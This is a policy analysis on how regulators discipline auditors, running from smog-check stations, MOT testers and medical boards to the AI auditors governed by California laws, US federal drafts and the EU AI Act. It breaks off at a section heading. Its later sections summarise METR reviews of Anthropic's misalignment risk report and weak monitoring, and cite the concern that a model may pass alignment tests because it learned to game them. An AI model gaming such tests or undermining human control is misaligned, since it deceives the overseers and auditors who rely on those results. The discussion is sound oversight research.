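California has tried punishing more smog-test stations, according to the Los Angeles Times article *'Widespread Fraud' in California's Smog Test Program* (Roosevelt, 2010). Nearly a third of the older cars that officials stopped for roadside tests in southern California failed, despite having passed at a station within the previous year. The state had been citing only one or two stations a year for fraud. Better data then let officials concentrate on the 200 worst stations, and they suspended 22 licences in less than a year.

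Enforcement later grew much more. The California Bureau of Automotive Repair's *Smog Check Performance Report* (2026) shows that cases the bureau built from suspicious test data led to two revocations in 2016, 280 in 2018, 342 in 2019 and 92 in 2025. The share of cars failing roadside tests fell from 19% in 2018 to 14% in 2025.

Revocations probably contributed to this improvement. The failure rate at the stations stayed roughly constant, so the cars had not obviously become cleaner. Cars that had passed at stations with suspended or revoked licences also failed more often at the roadside, which suggests that the bureau was removing the right stations. But the crackdown covered all of California, which left no part of the state for comparison. The bureau was also rewarding good stations with extra business, and drivers could refuse the roadside test. Some of the gain may have come from removing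 bad testers rather than deterring the others.

Sanders and Sandler found that reinspecting older cars at high-quality Californian smog-check stations changed air pollution, but reinspecting them at low-quality stations did not, so removing low-quality stations matters. The number of sanctions alone is a poor measure of success. California's Bureau of Automotive Repair warned in its *2024 Smog Check Performance Report* that fewer cases did not mean less fraud, because more sophisticated fraud takes longer to investigate. Texas has suspended or revoked the licences of 412 stations and 532 inspectors in one operation, according to its Department of Public Safety, but those totals do not show whether the remaining stations test more carefully.

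Britain measures its vehicle testers' accuracy by having government examiners retest a random sample of cars that have just had the annual MOT safety test. In 2019–20 the examiners found that 13.6% had wrongly passed, according to What Car?, a motoring magazine. RAC's *one in ten cars that pass their MOT should fail* reports that two years later 10.1% had wrongly passed and 2.1% had wrongly failed. Each survey covered about 1,700 cars, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop in wrong passes.

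The second survey led to 27 disciplinary actions and 164 warning letters, according to AM-online's *One in 10 cars passed by MOT garages should have failed* (2023). That is about one disciplinary action for every eight wrong results. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which runs the surveys, credits both its enforcement and new digital tools for the improvement, but the surveys cannot show how much each contributed.

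The DVSA treats fraud and error differently. It stops about 300 garages a year from testing, and successful prosecutions rose from 20 in 2021–22 to 32 in 2024–25, according to DVSA's *How we're tackling MOT fraud*. Many cases involve certificates for cars the tester never saw. For minor faults, the agency raised the threshold for considering disciplinary action from 30 penalty points to 40 in April 2025, because it thought advice and training could have resolved some cases (DVSA's *Improving MOT site reviews*). In California in the 1990s, officials credited training workshops with improving audit results, even though they had imposed no penalties.

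### Doctors and repeat offending

In the United States, state medical boards license doctors and can reprimand them, restrict their work or revoke their licences. According to California Healthline's *Doctors and Nurses*, a 2007 study by Grant and Alfred found that the severity of sanctions varied widely between boards, even for similar violations. Grant and Alfred recommended rehabilitation for doctors whose conduct could improve and revocation for those who kept offending.

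Medical boards also differ in how often they discipline doctors. KFF Health News' *Disciplinary Action Against Physicians Dropped 6% From 2006 to 2007, Report Finds* gives rates of 8.33 actions per 1,000 doctors in Alaska and 1.18 in South Carolina. Alaska has few doctors, so a few cases can change its rate considerably, but differences in doctors' behaviour are unlikely to explain all of a sevenfold gap. Nationally, serious sanctions fell from 3.72 per 1,000 doctors in 2004 to 3.05 in 2009, according to Public Citizen, a consumer group.

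Discipline rates vary partly because the boards differ. Law and Hansen (2010) found that medical boards with more staff, and those independent of the state government, disciplined doctors more often. They did not measure the quality of care. Still, a state that licenses AI auditors may punish very few of them if its regulator has no staff to investigate them.

*An Evaluation of Clinicians with Subsequent Disciplinary Actions* (2022) followed doctors in Washington State after a first sanction. It found common timelines in 12 years of sanction records, which could help a board decide when to check on a doctor again.

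A high rate of repeat offending does not prove that sanctions fail. Suppose 1% of all doctors receive a sanction over five years, compared with 10% of those who already have one. The second group was already more likely to offend, and its rate might have been 20% without the first sanction. Boards may also watch these doctors more closely and so catch more of their offences.

Differences between states offer a better test. Researchers could compare doctors who received light sanctions in one state with doctors who received heavy sanctions for similar violations in another. They would need to measure later harm to patients as well as later sanctions, since a strict board may also be quicker to punish a second offence. They would also need to analyse revocations separately, because a doctor who can no longer practise in a state cannot reoffend there.

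### Strict entry requirements

Regulators can also try to raise quality by making it harder to enter a profession. Morris Kleiner and Robert Kudrle tested this in *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?* (2000) by comparing the dental records of new US Air Force recruits from states with stricter and looser licensing rules for dentists. Recruits from stricter states did not have healthier teeth, although dental care cost more there.

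The recruits' home states differed in other ways that affect teeth, and the economists could adjust only for the differences they could measure. Higher prices might also have kept some patients away, cancelling out the public benefit of a real improvement in dentists' skills.

Discipline affects whether people who passed an entrance exam keep working to that standard when a client would prefer otherwise. A garage that passes a faulty car to keep a customer usually knows how to test it properly. Entry rules can change the incentive to please customers only indirectly, by limiting the number of competitors. In New York and Chile, fewer competitors meant stricter tests, but Europe's shortage of notified bodies delayed the approval of medical devices.

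## Legal powers to discipline AI auditors

California became the first US state to regulate who may conduct AI audits when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a compulsory register of AI auditors, and SB 813 lets the state designate the most expert of them as independent verification organizations (IVOs). As enacted, neither law sets a fine for an auditor who does poor work (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026; CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026).

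US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* as a discussion draft in June. Obernolte introduced its safety provisions in July as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Both would license IVOs, require the government to revoke licences in certain cases, and protect licensed IVOs from most lawsuits. The EU AI Act, which is already law, allows fines on auditors. A voluntary White House accord has no penalties for them.

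| | Who disciplines the auditor | Grounds | Sanctions | Routine inspection | What the public sees | Can injured people sue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1405 | California's Government Operations Agency | Any violation of the law | Removal from the register, referral to the Attorney General | Not required | The register | Under ordinary law |
| SB 813 | The same agency | Six factors, such as conflicts of interest | Suspension or loss of IVO status | Not required | Criteria for IVO status | Under ordinary law |
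| June draft, section 112 | Director of a federal AI centre | Seven findings | Compulsory revocation; also suspension or other discipline | Not required, but the Director can order a repeat audit | Combined findings from many audits | Only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | An Under Secretary of Commerce | Six findings | Compulsory revocation | Not required, but the Under Secretary can order a repeat assessment | Redacted reports on each developer | Only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct |
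| EU AI Act | National authorities, then the European Commission | Failure to meet requirements or duties | Restriction, suspension, withdrawal, fines | Monitoring at no fixed interval | A list of approved bodies | Under national law |
| White House accord | Nobody | None | None | None | Nothing required | Under ordinary law |

### California's compulsory register

From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the Government Operations Agency. A covered audit is one that examines the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law.

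To register, an auditor submits its contact details, any accreditations, the standards it applies and the basis for any claims it makes about the accuracy of its methods. The agency does not have to test the auditor's competence, and it must tell the public that registration is not an endorsement. Registration is therefore easy to get, but losing it would have a similar effect to losing a licence.

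The definition of a covered audit may leave out some important safety tests. SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5, for example, measured what the model could do, not whether controls required by a state law were in place. If such tests fall outside the definition, an organisation that lost its registration could still run them. A check on whether a developer had followed its own safety framework is more likely to be covered, because California already requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish.

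Registered auditors must follow recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist, and their reports must describe any important gaps in their access or evidence. They may not audit their own work or take on an audit if a financial or other interest would impair their independence. An earlier version of the bill banned auditors from working for a client for 12 months after auditing it. The enacted version only bars individuals from seeking or accepting a job with the client while they take part in the audit, so a developer could hire its auditor the day after the audit ends.

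### Complaints, corrections and costs

Anyone can report a registered auditor's misconduct through the agency's website. The agency may then investigate, but the law does not require it to inspect auditors no one has reported.

Few people will be in a position to complain. The auditor must give its report to the client, but AB 1405 does not require the client to publish it, and the client has no reason to object if it is too lenient. The auditor's employees are the most likely to know about a skipped test, and the law forbids auditors from punishing employees who report a suspected violation to the agency, the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner.

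Before removing an auditor, the agency must give it written notice and a reasonable chance to correct the violation or contest the removal. If auditors can keep their registration by doing the work they skipped, the threat of removal is weak. Suppose an auditor saves $400,000 by skipping tests and has a 2% chance of getting caught and having to do them later. Its expected cost is only $8,000. The agency can decide how corrections work, so it might be able to rule that some violations, such as inventing a result, cannot be corrected.

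The agency can also refer a case to the Attorney General. AB 1405 sets no fines, so the Attorney General would have to rely on other laws, possibly California's unfair competition law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. That amount would be trivial for a single bad audit, but a court could count many violations if an auditor had misled many customers.

Accountants have a different regulator. If the agency finds that a licensed accountant or accounting firm has violated AB 1405, it must notify the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its existing powers. The board already has procedures and staff for disciplining professionals, whereas the agency has to build its own. An accountant and another auditor who make the same mistake could therefore receive different penalties.

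The agency expected the programme to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). That estimate was for the bill's July 2025 version, which legislators later amended. The agency can charge annual fees up to its reasonable costs. If 100 auditors shared the estimated cost equally, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year, which a small non-profit might be unable to afford. More registrations or money from the state's general budget would lower the fee.

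### Voluntary IVO status

IVO status under SB 813 resembles accreditation. It means the state considers an auditor expert at assessing AI risks, but auditors can work without it. To receive it, auditors must show that they have enough technical expertise and are independent of the companies they assess. They may charge market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the audit's result.

The agency must write procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's status, and those procedures must take six matters into account:

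- failure to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations in the IVO's application, audit reports or required disclosures
- conflicts of interest that impair its independence
- inadequate documentation
- conduct that casts doubt on its integrity, objectivity or competence
- lapses in cybersecurity.

None of these leads automatically to a sanction, so the agency can suspend an IVO for a serious but correctable fault and reserve termination for worse cases. The law does not mention reprimands or fines. IVOs must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on their methods, funding and governance, but no one has to check a sample of their audits.

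According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of SB 813 would have created a specialist commission to set standards for AI audits and write procedures for suspending or ending any AI auditor's registration. The enacted law gives the remaining work to the Government Operations Agency and limits the procedures to IVOs.

Losing IVO status will hurt an auditor only if clients value that status. SB 813 does not require any developer to hire an IVO, and the office of Sen. McNerney, the law's author, describes the framework as voluntary. If someone sues a developer over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit met the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A court can therefore consider the audit without treating it as proof that the developer took enough care.

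Earlier versions would have given developers a much stronger reason to hire an approved organisation. In one, certification was a defence against claims for injury or property damage. In a later one, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Such protection would have made approval more valuable and losing it a harsher penalty. But it would also have made lenient auditors more attractive, since even a certificate based on a careless audit could have helped a developer in court.

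### Faster deadlines and other state laws

On 18 September Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which brought several deadlines forward. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, the agency must now publish its criteria for IVO status and procedures for ending it by 1 May 2027 instead of 1 January 2028. The summary gives two dates for when the register opens, 1 May and 1 December 2027. Both are more than a year before registration becomes compulsory.

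The order also called for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on stronger measures, including stationing IVO staff inside AI companies. Auditors who work on site could see evidence that a visitor would miss. But they might become friendly with the people they check, a risk that Chile tries to reduce by rotating the inspectors who visit its vehicle-testing stations.

California's SB 1119 deals with audits of chatbots used by children. AB 1405's definition appears broad enough to include an audit of child-safety controls that state law requires. But AB 1405 cannot impede or affect audits required by laws that take effect before it does. If the chatbot audits start before 2029, lawyers could argue about whether the auditors must register.

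Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits of AI developers from 2028. It sets competence and independence rules for auditors, but its penalties apply to developers. New York City's bias-audit law similarly penalises employers rather than auditors. Penalising developers gives them a reason to check an auditor's qualifications, but little reason to reject a qualified auditor who is too lenient. Legislators in Ohio, Virginia and Minnesota have proposed bills on independent verification organisations (IVOs).

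### Seven reasons to revoke a federal licence

Section 112 of the June draft would require companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest AI models to hire a licensed IVO to audit them at least every six months. The IVO would check whether the company had complied with the law and whether its safeguards against catastrophic risk were adequate. The Director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, would issue the licences.

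To get one, an IVO would submit a plan describing the tests and methods it intended to use. The Director would have to revoke the licence on finding any of the following:

1. The plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
2. The IVO has departed from its plan in a way that materially impairs its ability to do its job.
3. A material change has compromised its independence from the AI industry.
4. Models that it verified fail, or have failed, to achieve acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk.
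5. New technology has made its methods obsolete.
6. It has failed to comply with its obligations under section 112.
7. Any other finding shows that it cannot verify acceptable mitigation.

Some of these grounds for revocation concern misconduct, but an honest auditor's methods could become obsolete because AI advanced faster than expected. In that case, revoking the licence protects the public from bad audits without punishing anyone for wrongdoing. Suspending the licence until the auditor had updated its methods could protect the public equally well with less disruption.

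The sixth finding, that an IVO failed to meet its obligations, is the broadest because it covers even immaterial failures. An IVO that departs from its plan, by contrast, loses its licence only if the departure is material. One obligation is to tell the Director within seven days if an earlier conclusion is no longer valid. Read literally, the draft would require revocation if the IVO reported on the eighth day. The Director could write regulations that interpret the rule more sensibly, but a court might not accept them.

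### Judging auditors by how models turn out

The fourth finding depends on what happens to the models that an IVO has verified. The draft defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in specified ways, such as by helping with a biological weapon. Mitigation is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The Director could make the fourth finding before a disaster happened if tests showed that a model's safeguards were inadequate.

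Fathom, which campaigns for IVOs, supports letting the government revoke a verifier's licence when its work proves unreliable in practice. It also praises the FRONTIER Act for letting IVOs compete to improve their methods instead of writing one testing method into law. These positions are consistent because a regulator that does not prescribe how to test has less basis for judging an auditor's procedure and more reason to judge its results. An auditor judged by results also cannot protect itself just by completing a checklist.

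However, a good auditor's clients can still fall below the standard. Suppose a careful IVO has five clients, and each has a 3% chance per year of doing so for reasons no reasonable audit would have caught. The chance that at least one client falls below the standard is 14% in a year and 37% over three years, compared with 9% over three years for an IVO with only one client. The rule would therefore put the auditors with the most clients at the greatest risk, and it would discourage all auditors from accepting the developers most likely to fail.

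The rule might not deter poor work either. If carelessness raises the chance of failure at one client from 3% to 6%, and the licence is worth $5 million, carelessness costs the auditor an extra $150,000 on average. An auditor who could save $400,000 by skipping tests would still skip them. The Director could strengthen deterrence by examining how an audit went wrong before deciding on a penalty, but the draft makes revocation compulsory once the Director finds that mitigation has failed.

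### Fines for developers but not IVOs

Under the draft, a developer could be fined up to $1 million for each violation of the audit rules, and each day would count as a separate violation. The draft forbids an IVO to knowingly mislead the government in a report, but sets no fine for doing so. Developers and IVOs must both keep audit records for five years, but only developers can be fined for failing to.

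The Director would also have a general power to suspend, revoke or "otherwise" discipline an IVO's licence. This could include reprimands, extra training or limits on the IVO's work, but probably not fines, because US agencies generally need clear permission from Congress to impose them.

Dishonest auditors could still face criminal charges. Under existing federal law, a person who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement to the government can go to prison for up to five years. The lead auditor must sign each report and certify that it is accurate and complete, which would help prosecutors identify whom to charge. But the false-statement law does not apply to an auditor who carelessly skips a test and sincerely believes the report.

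The draft includes no specific power to bar an individual. If an IVO lost its licence because of one partner's misconduct, that partner could look for work at another IVO while innocent colleagues lost their jobs. The Director could try to prevent this through the rules on who qualifies for a licence.

### Near-complete immunity from lawsuits

People harmed in an AI catastrophe could rarely sue the IVO that had checked the model. Under the draft, an IVO licensed at the time of the audit would be immune from claims for losses resulting from a catastrophic risk of that model. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct, so businesses that suffered only property damage could not sue even if the IVO had lied.

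The draft takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a US law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. Under that law, the defendant must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, known there was no legal or factual justification, and disregarded a known or obvious risk that was very likely to outweigh any benefit. An auditor who skipped tests to save money might not meet this definition, even if the decision was reckless.

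Injured people would also need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases, but could not demand the IVO's internal documents until the court had considered a request to dismiss the case. An IVO that had followed its legal obligations and the Director's guidance could not be liable. The drafters copied the medical law so closely that one clause requires details about a "covered countermeasure" given to the injured person, a phrase that refers to products such as vaccines and makes no sense for an AI audit.

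The main argument for immunity is that auditors might otherwise refuse to examine the riskiest systems, as Brundage and colleagues warn. A catastrophe causing more than $1 billion in damage could bankrupt almost any auditor, and insurers may be unwilling to cover a risk they cannot estimate.

Lawsuits over catastrophes might also deter careless audits less than the potential damages suggest. If a large firm has $500 million to lose and a careless audit has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a catastrophe for which a court holds the firm liable, its expected loss is $50,000. For a small non-profit with $2 million, the expected loss is $200. Immunity removes little deterrence in such cases, although the probability is a guess and a large firm could give extra weight to a risk that would destroy it.

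A stronger objection to immunity is that victims would lose access to the auditor's money and insurance, and would have to rely on a developer that might already be bankrupt. Immunity also removes one of the few ways the public can learn how an audit failed, since lawsuits can force companies to reveal documents. Congress could limit these problems by capping an IVO's liability and requiring insurance up to the cap. Auditors would then know their maximum loss, and victims could recover something after an ordinary careless audit.

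### When revocation is the main threat

A regulator may hesitate to use a penalty that harms people outside the audit firm. If three IVOs each audited two of the six largest developers, revoking one licence would leave a third of those developers looking for a new auditor. The draft does not give them extra time to find one, and they could face daily fines for not having a licensed IVO. Developers would then have good reason to lobby for a failing auditor to keep its licence.

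This reluctance to revoke licences lowers the probability p in the deterrence condition. If a regulator is 10% likely to revoke a licence worth $5 million after a serious failure, the threat deters no more than a guaranteed fine of $500,000. The fine would also let the auditor correct its methods and stay in business.

Compulsory revocation can also encourage auditors to hide their mistakes. An IVO that discovers new evidence invalidating an earlier approval must report this within seven days. The report could show that a model the IVO verified had failed to achieve acceptable mitigation, and the Director would then have to revoke the IVO's licence. An IVO that expected no one else to find the problem would have a strong reason not to report it.

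The threat of revocation would also be weaker because Section 112 of the draft would expire three years after becoming law unless Congress renewed it, and developers would have up to a year to hire their first IVO. Suppose a licence earns its holder $1 million a year. With two years left, revocation would cost the IVO $2 million, so a 20% chance of revocation would offset a $400,000 saving from careless work. With six months left, revocation would cost $500,000, and it would take an 80% chance to offset the same saving. IVOs that expected Congress to renew the law would have more to lose.

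Revocation would work better alongside routine inspections and lighter penalties. The draft already gives the Director access to complete audit reports and the evidence behind them. It also lets the Director order an extra audit to reproduce or validate earlier findings, which amounts to re-performance. But it does not require a different IVO to conduct the repeat audit, so the original auditor could repeat a flawed test and would probably get the same result.

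### Changes in the FRONTIER Act

The July version of the FRONTIER Act corrects some of these problems. It drops the seventh finding and gives IVOs a defence when a model they verified fails. An IVO can keep its licence if it identified the fault in a report and recommended an adequate correction, and the failure occurred because the developer did not make that correction.

This defence protects an auditor whose client ignores good advice. It is less clear whether the defence protects an auditor that misses a fault in its first report and discovers it later, because it applies only if the failure did not result from any deficiency in the IVO's own assessment or methods. An IVO that honestly corrects its report could therefore still lose its licence. A simple solution would be to reduce the penalty for an auditor that reports its own mistake before anyone else finds it.

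The bill would also require developers to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each IVO report within 30 days. Under the June draft, the Director would publish only combined findings from many audits. Researchers could use the published reports to compare auditors and check whether later incidents contradicted the auditors' conclusions. Developers could remove trade secrets and details that threaten security, but the Under Secretary could review redactions that other officials considered excessive.

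The July version keeps the immunity but drops the clause that mentions countermeasures. Its fines for breaking the audit rules still apply to developers, not IVOs. The sections on IVOs provide for corrective action and revocation but do not mention suspension, so the regulator could have fewer options than under the June draft.

Only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would need an IVO. Smaller companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the same period would need an annual check on whether they had followed their own safety frameworks. The people who conducted those checks would not need a licence, so there would be none to revoke. They would also have no immunity, which would leave them more exposed to lawsuits than the IVOs that assess the most powerful models.

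The bill would require the government to report yearly on the market for IVOs, including how many exist, whether they can meet demand and what threatens their independence. This would help the regulator judge whether enough IVOs would remain to meet demand if it revoked a licence. Companies would not have to hire an IVO until a year after the government had licensed one with room for new clients.

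### Later bills in Congress

Congress had not passed any of these proposals by early December 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the original draft would have overridden state laws on how companies build AI models. AB 1405 might have survived because it regulates auditors. But it applies only to audits of controls that state law requires, and there would be fewer such audits if the federal government took over frontier safety.

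Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the revised bill with two newer proposals, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

The newer proposals give the government a larger role in checking models. The MONITOR Act would require official approval before a company could release an advanced model, while the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Officials could expose careless private auditors by checking the same models and comparing findings. Based on Ewert and Wagenhofer's model, however, auditors may work less hard if a very effective government office deters developers from making false claims.

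### The White House accord

The White House accord gives Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX until 31 December 2026 to hire outside auditors. According to Reuters, minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so an auditor could sign a contract before knowing what standards the client's controls should meet.

The accord gives no official the power to discipline these auditors. A developer could write penalties for poor work into the contract, but it would have little reason to enforce them against an auditor who was too lenient. Competitors and journalists could criticise a weak audit only if they could see it. The auditors have no special immunity, so people who relied on a false report might be able to sue, depending on state law and whether the auditor owed them a duty of care.

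California could eventually discipline some of the same auditors. From 2029, those who check controls required by state law will have to register, and they could lose the right to do that work if they violate AB 1405. Part of the auditing done under the accord would be mandatory, although the accord itself would remain voluntary.

### Notified bodies under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act gives regulators a wider range of sanctions than any of the American texts. National authorities designate notified bodies to assess certain high-risk AI systems, such as some biometric systems and AI in medical devices. An authority must investigate if it has good reason to think that a body no longer meets the requirements or is failing in its duties. It can then restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation, depending on how serious the failure is. If a country fails to act, the European Commission can impose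 these measures itself.

Notified bodies can also be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A testing group with €2 billion in turnover could be fined up to €60 million, and a specialist firm with €10 million in turnover up to €300,000. The lower limit protects small auditors from ruin, but the fine might not exceed what they save through careless work.

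When a body is disciplined under the Act, the authority must also assess the effect on the certificates the body has issued and order the withdrawal of any it should not have issued. If the body's designation is withdrawn, its other certificates can remain valid for nine months, provided the authorities confirm that the AI systems pose no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for them. These rules make it easier to close a bad auditor without stopping all its clients' business. Neither American proposal has an equivalent rule for reports by an IVO that loses its licence.

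Notified bodies must normally carry liability insurance, and national law determines when injured people can sue them. The conflicting French and German judgments on PIP breast implants show how much the outcome of such a suit can depend on the country. National authorities must monitor the bodies they designate, but the Act, unlike the EU's medical-device rules, sets no fixed interval for inspections.

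The rules on notified bodies have applied since August 2025, but these bodies will have little work until the rules on high-risk systems take effect. The EU has postponed most of those to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Notified bodies do not assess general-purpose models such as GPT-5.5 under the Act. The Commission's AI Office supervises their developers, so an outside auditor who wrongly approved a claim about biological weapons would not face these fines.

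## AI audits so far and the difficulty of judging their quality

New York City has required audits of some AI hiring tools since July 2023, and the European Union requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms. Outside organisations have also reviewed frontier developers' safety claims, but so far only with the developer's agreement. No regulator routinely inspects the auditors' work in any of these cases, so researchers know very little about how good AI audits are, though they know a fair amount about how the audits happen.

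### Hiring tools in New York City

Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers may not screen candidates with an automated tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* from the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law.

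The audit is mostly arithmetic. The auditor calculates the share of each sex and each racial or ethnic group that the tool selects, then divides each share by that of the group selected most often to get an impact ratio. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a low ratio does not by itself stop an employer from using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

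Few employers have published an audit. In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. Employers decide for themselves whether a tool influences hiring enough for the law to apply, so an outsider cannot tell whether an employer with no published audit is breaking the law or has concluded that it is exempt.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). DCWP had received two complaints in two years and had found one problem in its review of 32 companies (*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*). The Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations at the same companies. Some concerned the quality of the audits or the independence of the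 auditors (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

If all 17 were real violations, the city had noticed about 6% of them. The maximum penalty of $1,500 per violation per day deters little at that rate of detection. DCWP had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or did not post an audit, according to the Comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. Candidates have no reason to complain in those cases, because they do not know about the tool. California's register of AI auditors will also rely on complaints.

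The city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. DCWP has since gained a larger budget and more staff, and its new commissioner has made algorithmic decisions an early priority, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026). New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees. These changes may make employers more careful, but none gives the city a way to discipline an auditor.

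Audits under Local Law 144 should have been easy to judge, because anyone with the same hiring data can repeat the calculation and should get the same ratio. The Comptroller's staff found many more problems than the city did mainly because they looked harder, and a regulator can fix that with more staff and better training. Extra staff would only partly solve the problem of judging audits of safety claims, because two competent teams may look equally hard and still disagree.

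### Online platforms in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor's fee may not depend on the result, and a platform or search engine may not use the same auditor for more than ten years in a row. Large accounting firms did most of the first audits, which the platforms published in late 2024. EY audited Meta, for example, and KPMG audited TikTok. X chose FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia's owner chose Holistic AI, which specialises in testing AI systems.

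Auditors give a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments", or "negative" on each legal obligation. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that fails one obligation gets the same overall opinion as a platform that fails twenty.

The separate conclusions are more informative but hard to compare. The Act requires platforms to reduce "systemic risks", such as those to elections or children's wellbeing, without specifying how much reduction is enough. If one auditor reports fewer failures than another, it may have a client that complies better, weaker tests or a lower standard. Each platform normally has one auditor a year, so nobody can tell which explanation is right by comparing two opinions on the same platform.

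The European Commission receives the reports and can fine platforms up to 6% of worldwide turnover for breaking the Act. It can also demand information from the auditors and fine them for misleading answers. But the Act does not create a body to inspect the auditors' work, or require the national bodies that inspect accounting firms' financial audits to do so.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Reviews of frontier developers deal with less tangible questions. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, was low. In October, METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's (2026) assessment of that argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

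Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight. But the internal version contained examples, missing from the public one, that led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it. It removed nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments.

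A review of this kind can show that a conclusion goes further than its evidence, but not whether the models are aligned. If one of them later caused serious harm, a regulator would find that METR had judged the risk to be low and had also warned that the evidence could not rule it out. That would be a weak basis for accusing METR of carelessness. An auditor can protect itself this way, since an opinion with enough caveats is hard to prove wrong.

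A second review two weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was based on much more access. Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed an early-warning threshold that Anthropic had set for how much AI speeds up AI research. The two reviews covered different risks, so comparing them does not prove that deeper access changes conclusions. Still, a reviewer with only a document could hardly have measured the speed of research inside the company.

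Readers outside the company cannot fully check the second review either. METR was allowed to disclose whether Anthropic's redactions mattered. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's statement that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk were redacted.

### Telling carelessness from bad luck

When an auditor misses a serious fault, a regulator has to decide whether the auditor was careless. Suppose that 20% of auditors are careless and miss 70% of faults, while careful auditors miss 30% because testing methods are still poor. If each auditor examines the same number of faults, out of every 100 faults examined across all auditors, the careless ones miss 14 and the careful ones miss 24. Careful auditors account for 63% of the misses, so a regulator that punished every miss would mostly punish careful auditors.

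If better methods cut their miss rate to 5%, careful auditors would miss four faults, or 22% of all missed faults. The same rule would then be much fairer, even though careless auditors had not changed. How harshly a regulator can reasonably punish missed faults therefore depends on how mature audit methods are.

### No settled standards

Nearly all the audit systems that Raji and colleagues surveyed in other fields have specific rules about what to check, but AI safety does not yet have such rules. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies' claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity.

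In its report, Anthropic calls one possibility "somewhat unlikely" and describes catastrophic harm from another as "somewhat likely to be mitigated". One reader might take "somewhat unlikely" to mean a 15% chance and another a 40% chance, and a single bad outcome would not disprove either estimate. An auditor who approves such a claim has therefore not committed to anything a regulator could later test.

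Test results can also depend on choices that seem minor. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports that Anthropic has warned that safety tests can be easy to manipulate and hard to reproduce. Anthropic also warned that scores can change with the order of the answer options or with a switch from multiple-choice to open questions. Two careful auditors could therefore get different scores for the same model. Cotra writes that a model may also do well on a company's alignment tests because training taught it to game them.

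Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels, according to how much confidence they justify. They place the best current practice at the lowest level, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. For now, an auditor misled by a company can often truthfully say that no available method would have exposed the deception.

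### Rare and delayed harm

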